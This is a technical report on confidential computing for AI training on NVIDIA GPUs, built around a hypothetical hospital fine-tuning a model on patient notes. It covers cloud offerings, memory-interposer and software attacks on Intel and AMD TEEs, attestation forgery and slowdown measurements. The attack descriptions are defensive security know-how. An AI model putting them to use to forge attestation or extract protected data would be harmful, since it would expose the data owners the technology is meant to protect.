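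It is less clear how much of this customers can use yet. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the rack's announcement at the CES trade show in January 2026. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that by July the rack was running OpenAI's software in an NVIDIA laboratory. Neither the announcement nor the laboratory use shows that customers can rent the rack with its protection switched on.

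On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced wider support for confidential computing. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), says the company extended it to Rubin servers with eight GPUs and Intel or AMD processors, and to Grace Blackwell NVL72, the previous generation's 72-GPU rack. The only new cloud machine the report names uses Blackwell, so Blackwell is a safer assumption than Rubin for a buyer planning a protected training job for early 2027.

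The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, for customers who rent a whole physical server and want to run all its software themselves. Unlike ordinary bare-metal rental, it puts the provider outside the trusted boundary and lets the customer check the machine through attestation. NVIDIA also supports confidential VMs and confidential containers, which give each Kubernetes pod its own protected environment.

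### Why network adapters can't reach the GPU directly

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode on their B200 system blocked GPUDirect RDMA, the direct transfers between network adapters and GPU memory that multi-server jobs usually rely on.

The adapter is outside the trusted boundary, so letting it read the GPU's protected memory would give the operator readable data. The weight changes therefore go through the CPU. The sending GPU encrypts them into a bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts them inside the VM, encrypts them again for the network and hands them to the adapter. The second server reverses these steps, so each piece of data is encrypted and decrypted three times. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long this takes, so a hospital that needs more than one server should test it before signing a contract.

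The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard meant to remove the need for the bounce buffer. It lets a confidential VM check a device's identity and settings before admitting it to the trusted boundary. An admitted GPU can read the VM's private memory directly, and hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. If the network adapter also supports TDISP, it can again exchange data directly with the GPU.

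Every part of the chain has to support TDISP, including the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Intel's CPU implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. NVIDIA designed Blackwell for TDISP, but its white paper doesn't list TDISP support for Hopper.

Software is further behind. Linux first supported encrypting PCIe links and authenticating devices in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues report that more support was due in later versions. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper listed TDISP as an option for Blackwell with suitable drivers, but its later driver 590 supported only bounce buffers. TDISP was still unavailable in Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 tests, which used Linux 7.0.9 and driver 595. A supplier who offers TDISP should be able to name the exact CPU, GPU, driver and kernel version it works with.

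For now, the hospital can avoid the network problem by using fewer, larger GPUs. Its job needs about 116 gigabytes for the weights, the proposed changes to them and the optimiser's state. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, which leaves 67 gigabytes for intermediate results. On paper, one B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100 at this kind of arithmetic, so it could probably replace the four A100s in the hospital's earlier plan. With only one GPU, there would be no traffic over NVLink or between servers to protect.

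### Renting confidential GPUs

The cloud providers Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale now support NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, according to *Sina*'s report. It also says that Google is extending its support to A4X Max, its machines based on Blackwell racks. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) describes a smaller option, Confidential G4 VMs with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which became available as a preview in July.

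The smaller machine's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink, so the hospital's full training job wouldn't fit on one. If the hospital trained only a few million added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged, it would need far less memory, and one card could be enough. A preview is still a risky choice for patient data.

Most published examples involve running finished models. For example, NVIDIA reports that Apple will use confidential GPUs on Google's cloud to answer requests from Apple devices. The same protection works for training, but a provider that has tested it only on finished models may know little about multi-GPU jobs. The hospital should ask how many GPUs one confidential VM can have, whether NVLink traffic between them is encrypted, and whether the hospital itself can verify the attestation reports from both the CPU and the GPU.

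Google's AI chips, TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A customer who trains on them can still encrypt stored data and network traffic, but has to rely on Google's internal controls to keep its staff away from data in use.

Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers built on Nitro, the company's own combination of hardware and a small hypervisor. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. This may work well in practice, and it avoids passing data through a bounce buffer. But Amazon designs, builds and runs the whole system, so customers who want protection from the cloud operator still have to trust Amazon.

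The choice of chip matters most to companies that use several kinds. elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's chips, and argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. Encrypting the weights on a Blackwell server gives little protection if another copy sits unencrypted on a different chip. The hospital can enforce protection by having its key service withhold the data key from any machine that can't produce both reports.

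## Attacks on confidential computing and what it leaves unprotected

The hospital's key service releases the data key after checking two signed reports, so an attacker who can fake those reports could get the key and read the notes. Since October 2025, researchers have shown several ways to fake them. One needed a circuit board with $159 of parts, and others needed no special equipment.

### What the chip makers promise

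According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who alters traffic between the CPU and GPU, installs different firmware on the GPU, or moves the GPU from one VM to another.

Intel and AMD promise less for main memory. Neither company covers attackers who insert hardware between the CPU and the memory modules, and both leave customers to deal with some side channels. One paper described how a malicious host could infer a confidential VM's secrets by watching which parts of memory the VM uses. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (April 2026) that software inside the VM can prevent this by following the company's guidance.

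That guidance suits encryption libraries, whose developers often write code that uses memory in the same pattern whatever the key is. Training programs don't work that way. To split a note into tokens, a program looks up fragments of text in a table, and the parts it reads depend on the note. The hospital could easily avoid this particular leak by tokenising the notes on its own machines and uploading encrypted tokens.

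### Attacks on the wires to main memory

Main-memory encryption on servers lacks the message counter that protects traffic between the CPU and GPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up the stronger protection of its earlier design for personal computers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

Without a counter, writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone who has learned the encrypted form of certain values can recognise them later. The CPU also can't distinguish old data from new, because old encrypted data still decrypts correctly.

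Four recent attacks exploit these weaknesses, each using an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM.

| | Battering RAM (2025) | WireTap (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
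| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Effect on memory traffic | Redirects it | Only listens | Only listens | Discards some writes |
| Technologies affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attackers gained | Access to protected memory | Keys that sign SGX reports | Keys that sign Intel reports, and private keys from an AMD VM | On TDX, a VM's readable memory and a false measurement in a valid report |

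The cost figures for the first two attacks come from KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as within that attack's reach. Chuang and colleagues also broke the protections on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, even with an optional feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

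An earlier study had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and companies using the technology had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out the attack. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their listening equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board without that drawback. It runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker needs one brief visit and control of the hypervisor and firmware, and can then do everything else through software. The researchers have published the designs.

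These attacks target the CPU, and trust in the GPU depends on the CPU. None of them reads the GPU's own memory, which has no exposed wires.

### Attacks through software alone

Chip makers can't dismiss every attack as physical. *Mior*, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2026, interferes with AMD's SEV-SNP during startup, so part of the table that records who owns each page of memory is never filled in. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), this worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor. In another test, a malicious VM obtained signed reports that described a harmless one.

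An attacker using Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all of these, and AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model. The researchers tested one chip and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier attack, Fabricked, that exploited a related part of the chip with similar results.

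Skyfall, published the same week as Mior, recovers data left in the CPU's cache. It extracted a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but the researchers had altered that VM to pause while the key was in the right place. A real attacker would have to step through the VM's execution to find that moment. One such key could be enough to decrypt all two million of the hospital's notes.

Another attack is harder to recover from. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. The chip uses this secret and its firmware version to derive the keys that sign its reports. Someone who has the secret can therefore sign a report that lists a newer firmware version than the chip is running, so checking the version no longer helps. The hospital shouldn't accept reports from Milan processors.

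### How a stolen CPU key undermines the GPU

A GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware exists somewhere, but not that the hospital's VM is using that chip. The hospital relies on the software inside the VM to check the connection, and on the CPU's report to show that nobody has altered that software.

Suppose an administrator at the hospital's cloud provider has a signing key taken from another Intel server. The administrator runs the hospital's job on an ordinary machine and signs a false CPU report containing the expected hashes and their own public key. They pass the hospital's random number to a protected GPU elsewhere, which returns a genuine report. Both reports pass the check, and the key service encrypts the data key so that the administrator can read it.

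Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central part of this by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running work with no hardware protection. The stolen key came from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. It didn't have to come from the victim's server, so a thief could buy a suitable machine and take it apart at home.

Attackers can also mislead the customer without stealing a key. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include an attestation check. An attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the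 attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

| Problem | What is still genuine | What the customer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | The key, which belongs to a real CPU | Whether any protected VM exists |
| False measurement (DDRop, Mior) | The CPU and its signature | Which software is running |
| Diverted connection | The whole report | Which machine receives the data |

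A valid report is still useful evidence, because most dishonest administrators don't have a stolen key or an unpatched flaw to exploit. But it doesn't prove by itself that the operator can't read the notes.

### The vendors' replies

Both chip makers treat interposer attacks as out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, noting that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel has also indicated, according to Chuang and colleagues, that a microcode update can't change the encryption circuit, so a full fix needs new chips.

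Intel recommended an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop has since shown that the mode stops an attacker from switching another customer's VM into debug mode and reading its memory, but not from starting a malicious VM and giving it a trusted VM's measurement. The hospital should ask for the mode, but it can't rely on it to prevent false attestation reports.

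Revoking keys has worked in at least one case. The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that issued false reports signed with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject those reports. A verifier using an older saved list would still accept them. This is a particular risk on isolated networks, where saved lists are common, so the hospital should update its list before every job. Even then, Intel can revoke only the keys it knows were stolen.

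Software attacks usually get a fix, though it can take months to arrive. For Mior, AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. Server makers then have to release it, and the hospital has to rely on the operator, the company it is trying to guard against, to install it.

Chip makers sell confidential computing as protection from the operator as well as from other customers, so excluding physical attacks is less reasonable than it would be for a product that only protects customers from each other. In a slide deck titled *Confidential Computing The Developer’s View to Secure an Application and Data*, NVIDIA promises to protect code and data from "machine owners". An owner has physical access to the server and can take as long as they like to attack it. De Meulemeester and colleagues add other people who could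 get access, including contractors, anyone who handles the server in transit, and officials with a court order.

Some customers deal with this by trusting the operator. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that a timing attack on Intel's TDX didn't affect Flashbots' products because the company used cloud providers it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may be a sound business decision, but the reason to use TDX is to be protected from the hypervisor.

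Confidential computing still makes theft considerably harder. An administrator of an ordinary server can copy a VM's memory using software alone. If the server is protected and fully patched, they generally need physical access to the hardware or a stolen signing key, and large providers usually don't give the people who run the software physical access to the machines. The technology is much better at stopping one dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, than at stopping a provider that acts against its customer or obeys an order to do so. If the hospital can't accept the risk that the provider will act against it, it should train on hardware it owns.

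### Proving where a machine stands

One response to interposers is to check that a server is in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential VM is running in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has organisations endorse machines, on the grounds that interposers are harder to install at a well-guarded site. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services, which often accept servers from strangers, are adopting location checks or lists of approved CPUs. Intel says platform owners can also identify their machines by the certificates they hold.

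The simplest version for the hospital is a list of the exact CPUs its provider has assigned to it. The key service then rejects reports from every other CPU, so a key stolen from a second-hand server is useless. The list has to come through a reliable channel, such as the signed contract, because a dishonest administrator could otherwise add a machine to it. The hospital could do the same for GPUs, since each has its own identity certificate.

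These checks don't stop a dishonest operator, who supplies the list or controls the building it describes, and can open a server after someone has approved it. An independent inspector could seal the servers and check the seals later, which would deter secret tampering, but the hospital would have to trust the inspector.

### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues traced data moving between a confidential VM and an H100. They found that NVIDIA had left several parts of the traffic exposed, but they didn't extract any training data or weights.

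A malicious host could reorder, repeat or skip commands by changing the unencrypted information that the driver uses to manage its messages to the GPU. This might partly undermine the job's integrity. The researchers recommend encrypting the information too.

An observer could also estimate the size of transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor from their timing, because transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. This leak is minor for the hospital, because the size of a batch reveals little about the patients in it.

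A more worrying gap involves wiping GPU memory. The driver signs its instructions to wipe a section, so the host can't alter them, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected. A host that faked this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as wiped when it wasn't. The researchers didn't demonstrate data theft this way, and a full reset of the GPU should still wipe its memory before the host can see it.

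Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the path that carries the notes and weights because it runs through NVIDIA's CUDA software, whose main components are closed source. They infer that the software must encrypt this data, but they mark the path's security as unknown. They also tested only one GPU at a time, because their system didn't support protected groups of GPUs. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, but outsiders still need the code, or at least a detailed specification, to check the most important part of the design.

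### A malicious package inside a sound VM

Even if all these flaws were fixed, a malicious package in the hospital's training image could still steal the notes. The attestation check would pass, because the hospital recorded the image's hash when the package was already in it. The package runs inside the VM, so the CPU decrypts memory for it just as it does for the training program. The package can then send the notes to its author if the network allows the connection.

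Confidential computing can make this theft harder to detect. The hardware blocks the operator from reading a confidential VM's memory, so the operator can't scan it for malware. Monitoring has to run inside the VM, where a package that gains root can switch it off, or on the network, where it shows only encrypted traffic and its destination.

The same limit applies to anyone with legitimate access to the VM. If a cluster administrator can open a command line inside the training container, they can read the notes without breaking any encryption. The hospital should disable this command-line access in the measured image and prevent the cloud operator's staff from turning it back on through Kubernetes.

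The hospital therefore needs to block outbound connections even if its hardware protection is perfect. On rented equipment, the operator usually controls the firewall and could open it for the package's author. Hiding the notes from the operator doesn't help if the operator and author work together. A second set of network rules inside the VM, covered by the attestation report, would make such a leak harder, as long as the package can't gain root and remove them.

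## How much confidential computing slows training

Published estimates of training time with confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs range from about 11% longer than normal to more than 40 times as long. The highest figures come from a study that imitated link encryption in software, whereas real GPUs either use dedicated circuits for it or skip it. The remaining differences depend mostly on how much arithmetic a training job does each time its chips communicate.

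Overhead here means the extra time a training step takes with confidential computing, as a percentage of the time it takes without it. Some benchmarks measure lost throughput instead, which gives a smaller number for the same slowdown. If a job loses a fraction L of its throughput, its overhead is 1/(1 − L) − 1, so a 50% loss means 100% overhead.

### Cheap arithmetic, expensive communication

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran the same tests on a B300 GPU with protection on and off. They work for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took 7,038 milliseconds with protection and 7,029 without, a difference of 0.1%. The GPU's measured memory speed fell by about 9% with protection on, which is more than one would expect, since that memory isn't encrypted.

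The larger slowdowns occur when the GPU communicates with the CPU or with other GPUs. The B200 figures in the table come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 figure comes from Yin and Wang.

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a GPU kernel on one B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Copying data from CPU to B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce across four B200s | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
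| Small write from one B200 to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

The CPU normally queues launch commands while the GPU is busy, so a slower launch delays training only if the GPU finishes before the next command arrives. This happens often with small kernels and rarely with large ones. Launches are slower still when several GPUs share one protected group. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch in a group of eight.

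Copying from CPU to GPU is slow because the CPU encrypts the data in software on its way to the bounce buffer. This matters little for the hospital's notes. A batch of 64 notes is 360 kilobytes and takes about 32 microseconds to send at the protected speed. Set-up adds roughly 330 microseconds, according to Yin and Wang. A 100-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 8 seconds to leave the GPU instead of 2, but at one checkpoint an hour, the extra 6 seconds add only 0.2% to training time.

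In Asad and Grunseid's figures, all-reduce speed falls from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, so the same all-reduce takes 19% longer. This is a loss of nearly 16%, though they describe it as about 10%.

### The 40-fold slowdown

The most alarming results are from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They studied data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. The GPUs then combine their proposed weight changes by all-reduce. To save time, PyTorch divides these changes into chunks and starts an all-reduce for each chunk as soon as it is ready.

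In a ring of n GPUs, one all-reduce takes n − 1 rounds to add up the changes and another n − 1 to share the totals. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Each GPU therefore performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 4k(n − 1) in a training step with k all-reduces. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142 all-reduces per step, so with four GPUs, each performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. ResNet-50, a much smaller image model, needed five all-reduces, so each GPU performs 60.

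On four GPUs, the average training step across six models took 8.68 times as long with encryption. The paper gives a maximum of 41.6 times, for GPT-2 XL, although its detailed results list 42.4 times for the smaller GPT-2 Large. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

Lee and colleagues then increased the chunk size from 44 to 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. With the larger chunks, training GPT-2 XL on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without protection. Doubling the chunk size again slowed training, because it removed only one more transfer and each transfer took about two-thirds longer. They also report that the larger chunks made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster. That would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold, so the published figures aren't quite consistent.

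A bigger problem is that the researchers had to imitate the encryption between GPUs, because NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for protected multi-GPU training. They wrote their own encryption code, which ran as GPU kernels on the same processors that do the training. They checked the code against a real H100 in protected mode, and running times agreed to within 16% for image models and about 1% on average for language models. But that check used one GPU, so it couldn't test the encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

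On real hardware, Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits that run at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Measurements by Verma and Drean support this. Large transfers kept 94% of their normal speed on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell, and each exchange took 9 to 15 microseconds longer.

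An extra 15 microseconds for each of GPT-2 XL's 142 all-reduces would add about 2 milliseconds to a step. The unprotected two-GPU steps in the Lee study took 200 to 800 milliseconds, so this would slow them by 1% or less, plus some further slowdown from the lower link speed. The study also trained its GPT-2 models on one example per GPU at a time because memory was limited. Each step therefore had little arithmetic, which made any communication delay a larger share of the step than it would be with bigger batches.

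An older experiment also suggests that dedicated encryption circuits keep the overhead low. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, put encryption engines on an AI chip from the British company Graphcore and estimated less than 5% overhead for standard training jobs. They used a development board, and some of them worked for Graphcore.

The 40-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown a hospital would see on current hardware. The study also assumed stricter protection than Hopper offers. The formula is still useful because it shows why many small exchanges slow training more than a few large ones.

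### Measurements on real eight-GPU servers

Two groups published training measurements on real protected servers in June 2026. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential AI, trained two of the company's in-house models on eight B200s. One was a dense model with 41 billion weights, which uses all of them to process each token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights, which uses only some of them for each token. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones.

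| Job | GPUs | Published result | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense model, 16-bit numbers | 8 × B200 | 13.95 s to 15.8 s per step | 13% |
| 41B dense model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8 × B200 | 14.5 s to 18.0 s per step | 24% |
| 43B mixture-of-experts model | 8 × B200 | 2.16 s to 2.40 s per step | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 × H200 | 18.0% of throughput lost | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 × H200 | 32.3% of throughput lost | 48% |
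| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 × B300 | 21.0% of throughput lost | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 × B300 | 29.7% of throughput lost | 42% |

For a job that would take three days unprotected, 13% overhead adds about 9 hours and 48% adds about 35.

Both companies sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to make it look fast. Neither company's results are especially flattering, which makes them a little more believable. Verma and Drean ran each training job only once with protection and once without, usually measuring 80 to 100 steps. Asad and Grunseid first measured 16% overhead on a job where the true figure was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They recommend rebooting before every measurement.

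Slower links between GPUs probably can't account for the whole training overhead, although Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic on those links. For a 19% slowdown in all-reduce to add 1.85 seconds per step, all-reduce would have to fill about 10 of the original 13.95 seconds. But the GPUs averaged 627 trillion operations per second over the step, and Yin and Wang's similar B300 reached 1,574 trillion on pure matrix multiplication. At that higher speed, the arithmetic would still take 5.6 seconds, leaving 8.4 for everything else. Slower kernel launches and the extra delay on each exchange probably account for some of the difference.

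The paper's explanation for the FP8 result has a similar problem. It says that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the training step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But in the paper's tests, the unprotected FP8 step was longer than the 16-bit one. FP8 training needs extra small GPU kernels to rescale its numbers, and the time taken to launch them may be a better explanation. The paper's advice to use 16-bit numbers is still sound, because they were faster on this system even without protection.

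It isn't clear why Verma and Drean found about twice as much overhead for full fine-tuning on Blackwell as Asad and Grunseid did for 16-bit training. They used different models and training software. The name of the Llama configuration also suggests that it used SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions, which could have reduced the computation in each step.

On Hopper, the overhead was still 22% even though the links between GPUs were not encrypted. Verma and Drean found nearly the same extra delay per exchange on both GPU generations. They conclude that most of this delay comes from the GPU's firmware setting up each exchange in protected mode.

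### Why LoRA suffers more

LoRA had the higher overhead on both servers, even though it is the lighter method. The GPUs still run every example forward through the whole model and trace the errors back through it, but they skip calculating changes for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. The CPU still launches most of the same GPU kernels, plus small extra ones for the added weights, so protection adds roughly the same delay to a shorter computation.

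The published figures fit this account. If protection added the same number of seconds to a LoRA step as to a full step, the LoRA step would have to take 46% as long as the full step for Gemma and 63% as long for Llama. Both ratios are plausible, but Verma and Drean didn't publish the step times needed to check them.

LoRA also produces far fewer weight changes for the GPUs to exchange, so it should have slowed down less if link encryption were the main cause of the slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because GPUs still exchange the model's frozen weights during each step when those weights are spread over several GPUs.

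LoRA can still be faster than full fine-tuning when its percentage overhead is higher. If an unprotected LoRA step takes half as long as an unprotected full fine-tuning step, 48% overhead brings the LoRA step to 74% of the full step's original time, while 22% overhead brings the full step to 122%.

### Why inference figures don't carry over

Most published benchmarks measure inference, which means running a finished model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on B300 GPUs and gives no training figures. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured 35 to 74% more time between tokens on one H200 GPU.

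Software explains much of this range. After each token, the CPU has to copy the result from the GPU. Without protection, this happens in the background, but in confidential mode the program often has to wait for it. NVIDIA tested software that moves the wait to a separate worker thread. In a test by Asad and Grunseid, the same change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

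Training doesn't produce text one token at a time, so it gains little from that fix. It also exchanges much more data between GPUs than inference does. A cloud provider that promises "98% of normal performance" is probably quoting an inference result, so the hospital should ask for a training measurement.

### Estimating the overhead of one step

The hospital can make a rough estimate by adding up the time spent on arithmetic, link traffic and launches. Suppose it trains its 8-billion-weight model on four B200s, each with a full copy of the model, and divides a batch of 64 notes among them.

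Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With 8 billion weights and about 45,000 tokens in the batch, the step needs 6 × 8 billion × 45,000, or about 2.2 quadrillion operations. If each GPU does 600 trillion operations per second, close to the speed in the 41-billion-weight test, four GPUs need 0.9 seconds.

Each GPU has to send about 24 gigabytes for the all-reduce. This takes 130 milliseconds at 185 gigabytes per second and 154 milliseconds at 156 gigabytes per second. The number of launches depends on the software, and this estimate assumes 3,000 per step.

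| Part of the step | Unprotected | Protected, 15.7 µs per launch | Protected, 31 µs per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 900 ms | 900 ms | 900 ms |
| All-reduce | 130 ms | 154 ms | 154 ms |
| 3,000 launches | 10 ms | 47 ms | 93 ms |
| Total | 1,040 ms | 1,101 ms | 1,147 ms |
| Overhead | | 6% | 10% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for a group of GPUs, although the 31-microsecond figure comes from a group of eight. The estimate assumes that nothing overlaps, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out the fixed delay on each exchange and the time programs spend waiting for copies, which makes it too low. The measured results of 11 to 27% for full training suggest that the omissions matter more.

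The overhead depends heavily on batch size. If each GPU processed only one note per step, the arithmetic would take only 56 milliseconds, but everything else would take as long as before. The unprotected step would take 196 milliseconds and the protected one 303, an overhead of 54%.

On a single B200, processing the same 64 notes takes 3.6 seconds of arithmetic and requires no traffic between GPUs. The 3,000 launches add 37 milliseconds, or about 1%. Nobody seems to have published a training measurement on one protected Blackwell GPU, so the hospital should test this before relying on it. If the job can wait, using one GPU looks like the simplest way to avoid most of the overhead.

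### Reducing the overhead

CUDA graphs, an NVIDIA feature, reduce the time spent launching GPU kernels. The program records a sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this on an artificial inference step with 181 launches. Confidential computing lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds without a graph, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds with one. If graphs cut the hospital's 3,000 launches to a few dozen, the estimated four-GPU overhead would fall from 10% to about 2%.

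The sequence, including the sizes of the inputs, has to be the same every time, but clinical notes vary in length. The hospital can join notes end to end and cut the result into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, with markers that keep the model from mixing up patients. Graphs can cover the forward and backward passes of a whole training step. NVIDIA used them this way in the MLPerf training benchmarks, for speed rather than confidentiality.

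Some debugging tools prevent the use of graphs because they interrupt the model between layers. Tinfoil (2026) describes a test in which a tool for inspecting a model's internals had 33 to 38% overhead on eight H200s. Verma and Drean later cited this test as an example of the overhead without graphs. The hospital should use such tools on artificial notes in an unprotected environment and turn them off for the real job.

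Larger batches reduce the effect of every fixed delay, since the GPUs do more arithmetic per launch and per exchange. If a larger batch doesn't fit in memory, each GPU can process several small batches, add up the weight changes locally and share them once. With four batches of 64 notes per all-reduce, the extra 24 milliseconds of link time is spread over 3.6 seconds of arithmetic instead of 0.9. Combining batches this way doesn't reduce the number of launches per batch, and the model updates less often, so staff may have to adjust other training settings.

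Increasing PyTorch's chunk size is easy but probably helps much less on real hardware than it did for Lee and colleagues. Cutting 145 transfers to 9 saves about 2 milliseconds if each transfer takes an extra 15 microseconds. Larger chunks can also add time, because the GPUs have to wait longer before they start sharing data.

How a job divides its work among GPUs makes a larger difference. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in every layer, so the GPUs must combine intermediate results several times per layer. A typical 8-billion-weight model has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. With four all-reduces per layer, the GPUs would combine about 47 gigabytes of intermediate results for each batch of 64 notes. Under data parallelism, they would combine 16 gigabytes of weight changes. On four GPUs, link encryption would add about 71 milliseconds per batch with tensor parallelism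 and 24 with data parallelism. Tensor-parallel exchanges are also harder to overlap with computation, because the next calculation usually needs their results.

When Asad and Grunseid reduced tensor parallelism from eight GPUs to four in an inference test, the throughput loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. They didn't repeat the test for training. If a model is too large for one GPU, the hospital can use the smallest tensor-parallel group that fits it. It can also use pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU different layers, so that the GPUs exchange data only between consecutive groups of layers. Another option is fully sharded data parallelism, which spreads the weights over the GPUs and collects them in a few large exchanges. Lee and colleagues found that this method had only 21% overhead on two GPUs, even with their slow imitation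 of encryption.

The remaining savings are on the path between CPU and GPU:

- Keep the optimiser's state on the GPU. Some programs save GPU memory by updating the weights on the CPU instead. For the hospital, that means moving 16 gigabytes each way per step, which takes about 2.7 seconds at the protected speeds and 0.6 without protection.
- Test the data loader with pinned memory turned off. Pinned memory stays at a fixed location so that a GPU can fetch data from it quickly. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode it managed 4 to 11 gigabytes per second, while ordinary memory managed 15.
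- Reuse memory for repeated transfers. Yin and Wang found that small copies from newly allocated memory took 44 times as long in confidential mode, while copies into existing buffers took only 1.2 times as long.
- Install OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, as NVIDIA recommends, because it encrypts faster on recent CPUs.

The hospital should also check that NVLink is working. When Yin and Wang disabled it, the communication software switched to a path that carried about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, sending the 24 gigabytes for each step would take 40 minutes.

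### No measurements across several servers

All the training measurements above come from single machines, and there appear to be none for confidential training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid did not test transfers between servers, and Yin and Wang listed them as future work. This is a serious gap for large models, which train on hundreds or thousands of servers.

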